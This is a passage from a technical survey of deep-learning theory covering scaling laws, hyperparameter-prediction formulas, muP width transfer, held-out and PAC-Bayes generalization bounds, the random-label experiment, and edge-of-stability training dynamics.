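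Porian and colleagues tuned the optimizer for runs of 20 tokens per parameter, close to the ratio that Hoffmann's team recommended. This could have biased their result towards that ratio, although an additional analysis suggested that the effect was small. Their largest compute budget was about 23,000 times smaller than Chinchilla's. Over a gap that large, raising the exponent from 0.50 to 0.55 would increase the predicted model size by about 65%.

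Developers now often choose a smaller network than the compute-optimal one, because the formula counts only training compute and a smaller network also takes less compute each time someone uses it. In *CWM*, Meta's FAIR CodeGen team (2025) describes pretraining a 32-billion-parameter code-writing model on 8 trillion tokens, roughly eight times the compute-optimal amount. The team ran its small trials at the same ratio of data to model size as the final run. Otherwise, the trials would have measured how settings behave in a different kind of run.

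### What might set the exponents

Simon and colleagues list several candidate explanations for the power laws, including one based on the geometry of the data. Suppose the examples vary in $d$ independent ways, filling a $d$-dimensional space, and the network predicts a new example from its neighbours. As the number of examples $D$ grows, the distance between neighbours shrinks as $D^{-1/d}$. With $d=10$, halving the distance requires 1,024 times as many examples. If the error is proportional to some power of the distance, the loss follows a power law in $D$, with a smaller exponent for data with a larger $d$.

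Another explanation starts from how often each skill or fact is useful. Suppose a network learns the most useful ones first, and the $k$-th contributes an amount proportional to $k^{-(1+s)}$ to the loss until the network has learned it. After the first $n$, the remaining loss is approximately

$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-(1+s)} \approx \frac{n^{-s}}{s}$$

which is again a power law. Here the exponent depends on how quickly usefulness falls down the list.

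Both arguments give the right shape, so researchers cannot use the shape to choose between them. To predict an exponent before training, a researcher would need to know $d$ or $s$ for real text, and there is no agreed way to measure either. The exponents may also depend on the architecture and the optimizer, which are not part of either argument. Simon and colleagues see some recent progress, but researchers still have to measure the exponents.

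### Formulas for the learning rate and batch size

A developer who has settled on a size and an amount of data still needs a learning rate and a batch size. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained 3,700 language models to find out how the best values change with scale, using nearly a million GPU hours. Their formulas, which they call the Step Law, are

$$\eta = 1.79\,N^{-0.713}D^{0.307}, \qquad B_{\text{batch}} = 0.58\,D^{0.571}$$

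where $\eta$ is the highest learning rate in the schedule and $B_{\text{batch}}$ is the number of tokens per batch. Larger networks need smaller steps, and longer runs allow larger steps and larger batches. For 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the formulas give a learning rate of about 0.0016 and a batch of about 1.1 million tokens.

Li and colleagues kept this combination of size and data out of the fit, then trained 120 networks of that size on that much data with different settings. The predicted settings gave a loss within 0.09% of the lowest they found. Older formulas from Kaplan's team, the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and Porian and colleagues give learning rates of about 0.0003, 0.0008 and 0.0021 respectively, and their losses were 0.95%, 0.93% and 0.37% above the lowest. These small differences matter because, by Hoffmann's formula, making up a 1% higher loss at this scale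 would take about 25% more compute, while making up 0.09% would take about 2% more.

The Step Law also worked for networks of other shapes, for mixture-of-experts networks (in which each token passes through only some of the weights), and for training data with much more computer code. In the tests with other data, the settings it predicted gave a loss within 0.25% of the best. Li and colleagues call the law universal on this basis, but these runs all used AdamW with the same weight decay and a learning rate that fell to the same final value. When they let the rate fall to a tenth of its peak, the best peak learning rate was lower. An engineer who changes the optimizer, weight decay or learning rate schedule may therefore need different constants in the formula.

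For CWM, Meta tried many combinations of learning rate and batch size at eight compute levels, kept every combination within 1% of the best loss, and fitted its own formulas to those. Near-optimal settings covered a broad range. The formulas differed from DeepSeek's, which Meta attributes to its different training data. For the final run, Meta's formulas give a learning rate of about 0.0010 and batches of about 12 million tokens, while the Step Law gives about 0.0005 and 14 million. Meta used 0.0008 and 8.4 million. Nobody knows which of these was best, because Meta's largest trial used about one eight-thousandth of the final run's compute and Meta trained the full model only once.

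The wide range helps engineers, since a prediction that is off by 50% may raise the loss very little. But it also makes the exponents harder to estimate. If the loss hardly changes around its lowest point, small differences between seeds can move the apparent minimum a long way, so two teams can fit different formulas to equally good experiments.

Zhou, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training*, found a similarly flat region when they continued training a finished model on new data. They estimated how much compute a model trained from scratch would need to match the finished model's loss on those data, added the compute planned for the continued training, and used the total in formulas fitted to networks of 100 million and 500 million parameters. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the formulas predicted a learning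 rate of 0.00005. The average benchmark score was 51.3 at that rate, 51.0 at 0.00003 and 47.6 at 0.0005. The small trials had tested only three learning rates, all higher than the predicted one, so the prediction worked outside the range of the fit. The 0.3-point gap between the top two scores is too small to show that the predicted rate was the exact optimum.

The prediction also depends on which text an engineer uses to measure the loss. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, the Alice AI team at Yandex (2026) fitted formulas for a mixture-of-experts model with 80 billion parameters. When the team measured the loss on text held out from the training data, the formula gave a learning rate of 0.00051. When it averaged the predictions from several other text collections, chosen because losses on them tracked benchmark scores, it got 0.00082, with a standard deviation of 0.00021 between collections.

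The team had begun to doubt its first formula after a direct test with 2 trillion tokens. If the predicted batch size was close to the best, halving it and adjusting the learning rate should not have helped. But the model trained with the smaller batch scored significantly higher on ten of 59 benchmarks and significantly lower on one, with no clear difference on the rest. If the change had no effect, chance would produce about three significant differences on average at the 5% level, split between gains and losses. The results therefore suggest a real improvement, although the average score rose by only 0.46 points.

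Then a preliminary run of the large model became unstable at the predicted learning rate. The outputs of its expert layers grew rapidly and the loss jumped. The team's smaller models had shown no sign of the instability. HybridNorm had likewise failed at 3 billion parameters after doing well at 1.2 billion. The Yandex team eventually reproduced the problem in a network with fewer layers but the full width, which made it practical to test remedies. Adding a penalty on large outputs to the loss stopped the growth, and the final model trained stably at the predicted rate. A smooth formula for the best learning rate cannot predict a new kind of failure that begins at some width between the trials and the real run.

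Some predictions have held up well. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, studied DiLoCo, a method that trains copies of a model in separate data centres and combines their updates only occasionally. With two copies, DiLoCo's loss was 0.7% higher than that of ordinary training at 35 million parameters but 0.1% lower at 2.4 billion, so a comparison at only the smaller size would have favoured ordinary training. Charles and colleagues fitted formulas to results up to 2.4 billion parameters and used the predicted settings, without further tuning, to train models with 4 and 10 billion. DiLoCo again achieved the lower loss, as predicted. However, the largest model was only about four times the size of the largest in the fit, and better settings may exist at 10 billion parameters, since no search was done at that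 size.

### Carrying settings from narrow to wide networks

In the standard set-up, the best learning rate falls as a network's layers get wider. An engineer can rescale the network so that the best rate hardly changes with size, instead of predicting how it will change.

Engineers usually draw a unit's starting weights at random with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs. If each input has a size of about 1, positive and negative contributions largely cancel, and the weighted sum also has a size of about 1, whatever the width. In a training step, each weight moves in the direction that lowers the loss, so for inputs like those in the batch, the $n$ changes tend to push the sum the same way instead of cancelling. AdamW moves each weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$, so the sum can change by about $n\eta$. With a learning rate of 0.001, one step can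 change the sum by about 0.25 if the unit has 250 inputs, but by about 4, or four times the sum's initial size, if it has 4,000.

The maximal update parameterization, which Greg Yang and Edward Hu developed, corrects for this layer by layer. When the hidden layers become $k$ times as wide, an engineer using AdamW multiplies the settings of the narrow network by these factors:

| Weights | Spread of starting values | Learning rate |
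|---|---|---|
| From the input to the first hidden layer | 1 | 1 |
| Between hidden layers | $1/\sqrt k$ | $1/k$ |
| From the last hidden layer to the output | $1/k$ | $1/k$ |

Suppose the best learning rate for a network 256 units wide is 0.004. A network 4,096 units wide is 16 times wider ($k = 16$), so its hidden layers get a learning rate of 0.00025 and its input layer keeps 0.004. The output layer starts with weights 16 times smaller instead of the usual 4 times, which forces the earlier layers to change more during training. In transformers, the engineer also adjusts the scaling inside the attention layers.

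Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) tested the method in *Tensor Programs V*. They trained transformers of increasing width on a small collection of text. The best base learning rate stayed nearly constant with the method but fell in the standard set-up. They also tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings to train a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. The larger model did better than the published scores for a model of its size, and tuning took only 7% as much compute as the final training.

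The theory behind the method describes what happens as the network's width goes to infinity. Some ways of rescaling make the outputs explode or leave the network unable to learn. According to Simon and colleagues, every other choice leads to one of two outcomes. In one, each weight moves so little that the hidden layers' outputs on a given example stay the same, although the small changes add up to a different final output. In the other, the hidden layers' outputs also change, and these layers can learn to detect new features of the data. The maximal update parameterization gives the second outcome. Because training then approaches a definite limit as the width grows, the curve of loss against base learning rate should also approach a fixed shape, with its lowest point at a fixed learning rate.

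An engineer cannot work out from a limit of this kind how wide the small network has to be. Transfer from a width of 256 works only if the best learning rate has nearly settled at that width, and the theory does not fully explain why it so often has. Simon and colleagues describe early evidence that a few summary statistics of the network settle quickly and largely determine the best settings. Theorists can also keep a very deep network stable by shrinking each layer's contribution in proportion to either the depth or its square root. The two choices lead to different solutions in realistic transformers, and it is not yet clear which limit matters more. Li and colleagues add that engineers cannot use the method to predict the best batch size or to work out how to adjust the learning rate for more data.

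The amount of data explains an apparent conflict between the fitted formulas. The learning rate falls as $N^{-0.71}$ in the Step Law but as $N^{-0.36}$ in the formula of Porian and colleagues, who always used 20 tokens per parameter, so their larger networks also had more data. If $D$ grows in proportion to $N$, the Step Law's exponent becomes $-0.713+0.307=-0.41$, close to theirs. The argument from width, which makes the learning rate proportional to one over the width, gives a similar exponent. Porian and colleagues increased depth roughly in step with width, so the number of parameters grew approximately as the cube of the width and the learning rate would fall as $N^{-0.33}$. This ignores any separate effect of depth, so the agreement supports the explanation only roughly.

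### From loss to task scores

Developers want to know whether a model will solve problems, and a predicted loss is only indirect evidence of that. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model must get every step right. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it solves about 1% of such problems. At 90% it solves about 12%, and at 99% about 82%. So the success rate per step may improve smoothly with scale while the score stays near zero in every small run and then climbs quickly. Multiple-choice tests cause a similar difficulty, because small models often score no better than guessing.

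Predicting which of two choices will score higher is easier than predicting the scores themselves. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 datasets to test whether small models can identify the better dataset for large ones. Ranking the datasets by the scores of models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better dataset at 1 billion parameters for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Eight methods based on scaling laws did no better for the same compute. On several benchmarks, predictions improved when the researchers measured the probability that a small model assigned to the correct answer instead of counting correct answers. That probability can rise long before the model starts getting answers right.

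Predicting a model's score on a task is less reliable. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho reviewed published results and found that task performance scaled predictably in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment, such as measuring the loss on a different dataset, could change the trend completely.

Yandex's results show how much the choice of text for measuring loss can matter. The team ranked its trial models by loss and by average benchmark score, and compared the two rankings. The agreement score was 42% with text held out from the training data, 87% with a selected set of web pages, and 93% or 94% with selected code or benchmark data. The higher figures partly reflect how the data was selected. The team picked the code datasets because they agreed with programming benchmarks, and loss measured on benchmark data should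 track benchmark scores. Testing on models chosen after the datasets would be fairer. But the 42% figure is a serious reason for caution about tuning a model by its held-out loss, which is the usual practice.

Gains from better training data can also disappear in longer runs. In short experiments, the Yandex team repeated encyclopedia pages known to contain the answers to a factual test, then tried adding rewritten versions of the pages and questions about them. The additions raised the score by 6.9 points over repetition alone. When the team included similar material in a much larger collection for a long run, the expected gains did not appear, and some scores were lower than in shorter runs. The team's explanation is that each useful fact made up a smaller share of the larger collection. Generating rewrites for about 30% of a much broader set of factual pages brought back a gain of about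 3 points in another short run. A longer run that combined this with all the other data improvements gained about 5 points.

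## What can be proved about accuracy on new data

A formula fitted to small training runs can fail without warning at a new size. Once a network is trained, however, an engineer can prove a limit on its error rate using only a test set.

### The held-out bound

Suppose the engineer scores the finished digit reader on 10,000 images that played no part in training it or choosing it. Let $a$ be its true accuracy, the probability that it reads a new digit correctly, and $\hat a$ its measured accuracy on $n$ test images. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of $n$ independent numbers between 0 and 1 is likely to stray from its expected value. Counting each correct answer as 1 and each mistake as 0 gives

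$$P\big(|\hat a-a|\ge t\big)\le 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$, the risk of being wrong that the engineer accepts, and solving for $t$ gives the margin:

$$t=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the margin is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. If the network read 98.2% of the test images correctly, its true accuracy is between 96.8% and 99.6% with 95% confidence. This means that the measured accuracy would differ from the true accuracy by more than the margin on at most one test set in 20. The formula does not depend on the architecture, the number of weights or how the network was found, so the same guarantee applies to a network designed by an agent that rewrote its own training code.

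The margin is wide because it must cover every possible accuracy, including 50%, where scores vary most. A tighter version uses the measured error rate. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) applied it to digit classifiers that got 1.3 to 1.8% of 10,000 test images wrong, and the upper limits on the true error were only about 0.5 percentage points above the measured error.

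Now suppose the engineer uses the same 10,000 images to pick the best of 1,000 networks. She can allow each network a risk of $\delta/1000$. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so the total risk is still at most $\delta$. The margin becomes

$$t=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2\cdot 1000/\delta)}{2n}}\approx 0.023$$

All 1,000 measured accuracies, including the winner's, are then within 2.3 points of their true values with 95% confidence. The margin depends on the logarithm of the number of networks, so a million candidates would widen it only to 3.0 points.

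This calculation applies only if the engineer fixed the list of configurations before seeing any scores, which rules out Bayesian optimization and language-model agents. Suppose a search runs 1,000 trials and uses only whether each new network beat the best so far. Depending on those results, it could have trained any of about $2^{1000}$ networks, and the formula gives a margin of 19 points. This is a worst case, but the retests of ImageNet classifiers found far less damage from years of reuse. Scoring the final choice on 10,000 fresh images brings the margin back to 1.4 points.

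Hoeffding's inequality also needs independent test items. If 100 people each wrote 100 of the digits, one untidy writer could cause dozens of mistakes. In the extreme case, where the network classifies either all or none of each person's digits correctly, the test set holds only 100 independent results and the margin is 13.6 points.

The test items must also come from the same distribution as the inputs the network receives in use. If a tenth of those inputs are digits from a type of form missing from the test set, the test gives no information about them. The network might misread them all, which would lower the guaranteed accuracy from 96.8% to 87.1%. Collecting more test images from the forms already in the test set would not help.

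### Guarantees from the training data

Theorists have long wanted a similar guarantee from the training data alone. It would save engineers from setting labelled examples aside, and it might explain why networks do well on new examples. But Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to training accuracy, because training fitted the weights to the same examples used to measure it.

The classical solution is uniform convergence. Theorists prove that training error and true error are close for every function the network could compute, which must include the one that training picks. Let $H$ be the set of these functions, $R(h)$ the true error rate of a function $h$, and $\hat R(h)$ its error rate on the $n$ training examples. A uniform convergence bound is a number $\epsilon$ for which

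$$P\Big(\sup_{h\in H}\big|R(h)-\hat R(h)\big|\le\epsilon\Big)\ge 1-\delta$$

The simplest way to get a bound is to apply the union bound to all of $H$. If a computer stores each of the digit reader's 79,510 weights in 32 bits, $H$ has at most $2^{2{,}544{,}320}$ members. With 55,000 training images, the margin is 4.0, or 400 percentage points. An error rate can't exceed 100%, so the bound is vacuous. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 350 million training images.

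Counting settings of the weights is crude, because many settings compute the same function. Theorists therefore use measures of capacity, which depend on what the functions can do. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples that the functions in $H$ can label in every possible way. Rademacher complexity measures how well the best function in $H$ matches random labels $\sigma_i$, each +1 or −1, on average:

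$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_n(H)=\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{h\in H}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,h(x_i)\Big]$$

For functions that output +1 or −1, the Rademacher complexity of a set of functions $H$ is 1 if $H$ can match any labels and close to 0 if it can hardly beat chance. A low value guarantees a small gap between training error and true error. Dziugaite and Roy note that 72 units in the first layer are enough to make VC bounds vacuous on 55,000 digit images, and the digit reader has 100 units in that layer. Theorists could still hope that training kept networks within a much simpler part of $H$, perhaps helped by regularization, meaning techniques such as weight decay and dropout that discourage memorising.

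### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested that hope by training standard image classifiers on labels drawn at random. They kept the photographs, the architectures and the hyperparameters the same. There was nothing to learn, so a network that was confined to simple functions should have failed to fit the labels. These are the results on CIFAR-10 without weight decay or altered copies of the images:

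| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1.65 million | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1.39 million | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1.74 million | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |

The networks memorised nearly all of the 50,000 random labels, and training time increased by only a small factor compared with true labels. On new images, they did no better than guessing among the ten classes. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.2% of more than a million random labels from 1,000 categories. Networks also fitted images of pure noise.

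A capacity bound has to hold for every distribution of data, including one with random labels. On random labels, the network's training error is 0% and its true error is 90%, so the bound must allow a gap of at least 90 points. When the same network is trained on true labels, the bound therefore guarantees only that the error is at most about 90%. Any bound that depends only on the architecture and the training algorithm has this defect, including bounds based on uniform stability, the requirement that replacing one training example hardly changes the trained network's loss on any input. Two members of the team, Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, had recently published a stability bound for gradient descent.

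Regularization did not restrict the networks enough to explain their accuracy on new images. Even with weight decay and dropout, the ImageNet network fitted 91.2% of the random labels. When trained on true labels without regularization, it classified 59.8% of new images correctly, compared with 77.8% with every technique on and 0.1% for guessing. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with a single hidden layer and $2n+d$ weights can match any labels on $n$ examples with $d$ input numbers each. For CIFAR-10, that is about 103,000 weights, far fewer than any network in the table has.

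### Why narrowing the set of functions may not be enough

Theorists responded with bounds that depend on the trained weights, such as how far they moved from their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, computed several such bounds for a five-layer digit classifier trained on one example per step. As they added training examples, the test error fell roughly as $n^{-0.43}$, but the bounds grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$ because the weights moved further when there were more examples to fit. At these rates, 16 times as many examples would cut the test error to less than a third and raise the bounds more than sixfold. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

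They then proved that uniform convergence can fail no matter how someone narrows the set of functions. Their simplest example is a linear classifier with two classes. Each input has a few coordinates that reveal its class and a huge number that contain only noise. Training produces weights that point in the right direction on the informative coordinates but also store the noise from every training example.

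In their set-up, the informative coordinates add 4 to an input's score for the correct class, and the classifier is right whenever the total score is positive. A training example gets about 32 more, because its own noise matches the noise stored in the weights. A new example's noise doesn't match the stored noise, so with 1,000 noise coordinates per training example, it adds 0 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1. New examples therefore score about 4 on average, and the classifier gets almost all of them right.

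Suppose the sign of the noise is reversed in every training example. The scores become about $4-32=-28$, and the classifier gets every example wrong. This altered dataset was exactly as likely to be drawn as the original, since positive and negative noise are equally likely. A uniform convergence bound can exclude a few unlikely datasets, but they must be the same ones for every classifier. Each classifier has its own bad dataset, and together these are too likely to exclude. The bound must therefore cover some dataset on which a classifier with almost no true error gets every example wrong, so $\epsilon$ is near 1. This holds even if $H$ contains only the classifiers that training produces, all of them accurate.

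Nagarajan and Kolter saw the same effect in a network with 100,000 hidden units that learned to tell which of two concentric spheres a point was on. When they moved each training point to the other sphere and swapped its label, the network misclassified all the moved points, although its test error was low. They conjecture that gradient descent finds class boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have many tiny irregularities near the training points.

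Their proof covers constructed examples without explicit regularization, so it does not rule out uniform convergence for every real network. It also applies only to two-sided bounds, which limit the gap in both directions, though nearly all existing techniques produce such bounds. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that the result is compatible with the classical theorem that learnability requires uniform convergence. That theorem is about a whole class of problems, while the puzzle about neural networks concerns one algorithm on one distribution.

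### PAC-Bayes and compression bounds

The union bound gave every function an equal share of the risk $\delta$. A theorist can instead give some functions a larger share, provided she decides before seeing the data. If function $h$ gets the share $P(h)$ and the shares add up to 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every function satisfies

$$R(h)\le\hat R(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac1\delta}{2n}}$$

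The margin now depends on the function's own share rather than on the number of other functions. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, recommends giving larger shares to functions with short descriptions. If a trained network compresses to a file of $C$ bits, then $\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}$ is at most $C\ln 2+2\ln C$. A low training error and a small file together guarantee a low true error, even if the architecture could have memorised random labels. The bound still holds if $P$ is badly chosen, but it is looser.

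However, the file has to be very small. With 55,000 training images, a one-kilobyte file puts the bound 22 percentage points above the training error, and the digit reader's uncompressed weights take up 318 kilobytes. Even so, according to Wilson, Lotfi and colleagues proved in 2022 that a network with millions of parameters has an error rate of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10, with 95% confidence.

PAC-Bayes bounds apply the same idea to a randomized network, which draws its weights afresh from a distribution $Q$ for each prediction. In a common form,

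$$R(Q)\le\hat R(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln\frac n\delta}{2(n-1)}}$$

where $R(Q)$ and $\hat R(Q)$ are average error rates over the draws, and $P$ is a distribution over weights that the theorist fixes before seeing the data. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$, measures how far $Q$ is from $P$. If the loss is flat around the trained weights, many nearby settings work about as well, so $Q$ can be broad and the divergence small.

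Dziugaite and Roy used this to get what they believed were the first non-vacuous bounds for trained networks with more weights than training examples. They trained six networks with 326,000 to 2.4 million weights to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, then used gradient descent again to find the $Q$ with the lowest bound. A slightly sharper version of the formula gave upper bounds on the error of 16.1% to 22.3% across the six networks. The randomized networks misclassified about 3.4% of the test images. For the network with the lowest bound, the divergence was equivalent to about 7,400 bits, compared with 15 million bits for its weights at full precision. When they trained a network of similar size on random labels, the divergence was 39 times as large and the bound exceeded 100%, so this bound, unlike the capacity bounds, can be used to tell learning from memorising.

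To extend these bounds to language models, researchers had to deal with tokens that depend on one another and a loss with no upper limit. Wilson cites non-vacuous bounds for models with billions of parameters from Lotfi and colleagues (2024) and Finzi and colleagues (2025), and adds that some recent bounds get tighter as models grow. All these bounds concern the prediction of text like the training text, so they do not guarantee that a model's answers are true.

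Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, object that the 2024 bounds apply to versions of models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA 2 that researchers had rounded, compressed and fine-tuned. Wilson answers such objections by noting that compressed networks often perform nearly as well as the originals, and that the newest bounds do not rely on compression.

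Than and Phan claim bounds of 30 to 56% on the true error of 30 unaltered ImageNet classifiers. The random-label experiment casts serious doubt on that claim. The simplest version of their bound is the training error plus 36.65 points for every network, and the added amount doesn't depend on the labels. The network that Zhang and colleagues fitted to random ImageNet labels had a training error of 4.8%. The formula would therefore limit its true error to about 41%, but the true error was 99.9%.

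### Two readings of the record

On one reading, the random-label experiment discredited theorists' attempt to show that trained networks come from a simple set of functions and to derive useful error limits from that. The resulting puzzle, as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) states it, is that the learning algorithm has no simple model class yet generalizes well. Nagarajan and Kolter's examples suggest that even a much smaller set of functions might not have helped. Part of the field has since changed its aims. The emerging theory that Simon and colleagues describe puts accurate predictions of average behaviour ahead of rigorous worst-case bounds.

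Wilson thinks that understanding deep learning never required rethinking generalization, because much simpler models behave the same way. One of his examples is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that increases with each power of $x$. It can fit pure noise exactly, but if the data lie on a straight line, it produces a straight line, because higher powers are penalized more. The model is biased toward simple functions but not restricted to them. In Wilson's view, neural networks have a similar bias, and bounds with unequal shares, which are decades old, describe it correctly.

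He also argues that this preference does not come mainly from gradient descent. In one experiment he cites, researchers drew weights at random until they found a network with low loss, and such networks did about as well on new data as trained ones. This suggests that simple functions take up most of the low-loss region.

Wilson is right that the experiment rules out only bounds that ignore the data, and that older mathematics can distinguish the two cases. But a compression bound takes as given that a particular trained network compresses well. It doesn't explain why training on photographs produces such networks, and Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks seem more strongly biased toward simple functions. Dziugaite and Roy's bounds were also roughly five to seven times the measured error, which leaves much of the networks' accuracy unexplained.

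A bound on an altered network may not explain the original's accuracy. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, setting the noise weights to zero gives a classifier with few weights and a good bound. They prove that uniform convergence cannot extend that bound to the original classifier, although both classifiers are accurate.

Finding the right measure of simplicity is hard even for linear models. Zhang and colleagues fitted one exactly to the digit images, without regularization, and it got 1.2% of new digits wrong. Their method picks the exact fit with the smallest weights, which could have explained the low error. But when they preprocessed the images, the size of the weights rose from about 220 to 390 while the error fell to 0.6%.

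### Choosing between two architectures

An engineer choosing between two architectures gets little help from bounds based on training data. She can calculate a VC bound before training, but for networks of realistic size it is vacuous for both. PAC-Bayes and compression bounds require trained networks, so she would still have to train both. Even then, if one network's error is at most 16% and the other's at most 20%, either could be more accurate.

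In Dziugaite and Roy's experiment, choosing a network by its bound would have been a mistake. The network with one hidden layer of 600 units had the lowest bound, 16.1%, but its test error before randomization was 1.8%, the joint highest of the six. The network with three such layers had the second-highest bound, 20.1%, and the lowest test error, 1.3%.

A researcher can use held-out data to show, with 95% confidence, that one trained network is more accurate than another. If she compares their scores on the same 10,000 images, Hoeffding's inequality requires a lead of 2.7 percentage points. A smaller lead is enough if she looks only at the images that exactly one network gets right. With 200 such images, she needs a lead of 40, or 0.4 points on the full set. If the networks were equally accurate, each would be equally likely to be right on any one of these images, and the inequality puts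 the chance of a split at least as uneven as 120 to 80 below 4%.

This settles which of two particular networks is more accurate, but retraining them with other seeds might reverse the order. A guarantee about an architecture would have to cover its average accuracy over all seeds, so each training run counts as a single observation. With ten runs, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 43 points, because it allows for accuracies anywhere between 0% and 100%. Engineers get much narrower margins by assuming that future runs will vary about as much as the ones they have seen. Without such an assumption, a margin of 1.4 points would take 10,000 training runs of each architecture.

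## What can be proved about training, its cost and the complexity of the result

An engineer can use a held-out test set to prove a limit on a finished network's error rate. Before paying for the computing, she might also want proof that training will succeed. Theorists study this under the heading of complexity, which covers three separate questions: whether training reaches a good set of weights, how much computation it takes to get there, and how complicated the resulting function is. A favourable answer to one does not guarantee a favourable answer to the others. For example, the rule "count the ones and check whether the total is odd" fits on one line, yet gradient descent can hardly learn it from examples.

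### What gradient descent is guaranteed to reach

The usual theorem assumes that the loss is smooth, meaning that its curvature never exceeds some number $K$ in any direction. One step of gradient descent then lowers the loss by at least

$$\eta\left(1-\frac{K\eta}{2}\right)\|\nabla L\|^2$$

which is positive whenever the learning rate $\eta$ is below $2/K$. With $\eta = 1/K$, the loss falls by at least $\|\nabla L\|^2/(2K)$ per step. If the gradient stayed longer than $\epsilon$ for $T$ steps, the loss would fall by more than $T\epsilon^2/(2K)$ in total. It cannot fall by more than $\Delta$, the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. So gradient descent reaches a point where the gradient is no longer than $\epsilon$ within $2K\Delta/\epsilon^2$ steps, the figure that *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* (2017) gives. An untrained digit reader has a loss of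 about 2.3. If $K$ were 20, it would need at most 920,000 steps to bring the gradient down to 0.01.

This is the same limit as for the one-weight loss $\theta^2$. For a loss $\tfrac12 S\theta^2$, which has curvature $S$, each step multiplies $\theta$ by $1-\eta S$. With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.1 and a curvature of 15, the factor is −0.5, and the weight shrinks towards zero. With a curvature of 25, the factor is −1.5, and a weight that starts at 1 is above 3,000 after 20 steps. The boundary between shrinking and growing is a curvature of 20, which is $2/\eta$.

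The theorem has a weak conclusion, because a point with a small gradient can be a minimum, a saddle or a local maximum. When all the digit reader's weights are zero, it gives every digit a probability of 10%, and if the ten digits are equally common in the training set, every entry of the gradient is exactly zero. Gradient descent started from that point would never move, yet it would satisfy the theorem. Engineers avoid this point by starting from random weights, but *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* stresses that a small gradient does not in general imply any kind of optimality. *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021) constructs losses on which stochastic gradient descent converges to a local maximum.

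Do, Hannibal and Jentzen (2024) proved in *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* that a broad class of training methods is likely to miss the lowest possible loss for networks built from units that output zero when their sum is negative. Training can get stuck, for example, when a unit's sum is negative on every training example. The unit then always outputs zero and its weights receive no gradient, so they don't change unless changes in earlier layers make the sum positive on some example. Missing the lowest loss need not matter much, however. The networks in the random-label experiment fitted nearly every example, whether or not their loss was the lowest possible.

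Theorists have proved that gradient descent with small steps drives the loss close to zero in extremely wide networks whose weights barely change during training. Such a network stays almost linear in its weights, so its loss behaves much like a convex one. Networks in ordinary use change their hidden layers a great deal during training, so the result doesn't apply to them.

### Training at the edge of stability

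All these guarantees require a learning rate below 2 divided by the curvature, and ordinary training drifts up to that limit. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) documented this in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* by tracking the sharpness, which is the curvature in the steepest direction. One of their networks had two hidden layers of 200 units and learned 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a learning rate of 0.01, so the limit on its sharpness was 2/0.01 = 200. The sharpness climbed to 200, and the weights then began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, a little further each time, as in the one-weight example. About 215 steps later, the loss jumped.

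A quadratic loss would have diverged, but the network's loss started falling unevenly again and the sharpness stayed near 200. When Cohen, Kaur and colleagues cut the learning rate of a similar run by a third, the sharpness immediately began to climb towards the new limit of 300. They found the same pattern in eleven combinations of architecture and non-linear function and in a small transformer trained on text.

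An engineer could meet the theorem's condition by taking smaller steps, but training would take much longer. In a standard image classifier called VGG, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,228 when the steps were tiny. To always stay below the limit, the learning rate would have to be under 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps. With a learning rate of 0.16, the same network finished in 329 steps. Older advice was to set the learning rate to one divided by the current sharpness, which makes the loss fall at every step. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues tried this, and it did clearly worse than a learning rate fixed at one divided by the initial sharpness.

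They could not explain why training survives. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, give an explanation that builds on earlier work by some of the same researchers. Let $\bar\theta$ be the centre of the swings, $u$ the steepest direction, $S$ the sharpness and $x$ the current distance from the centre. The gradient at the displaced point is approximately

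$$\nabla L(\bar\theta + xu)\approx \nabla L(\bar\theta)+xS\,u+\tfrac12x^2\,\nabla S$$

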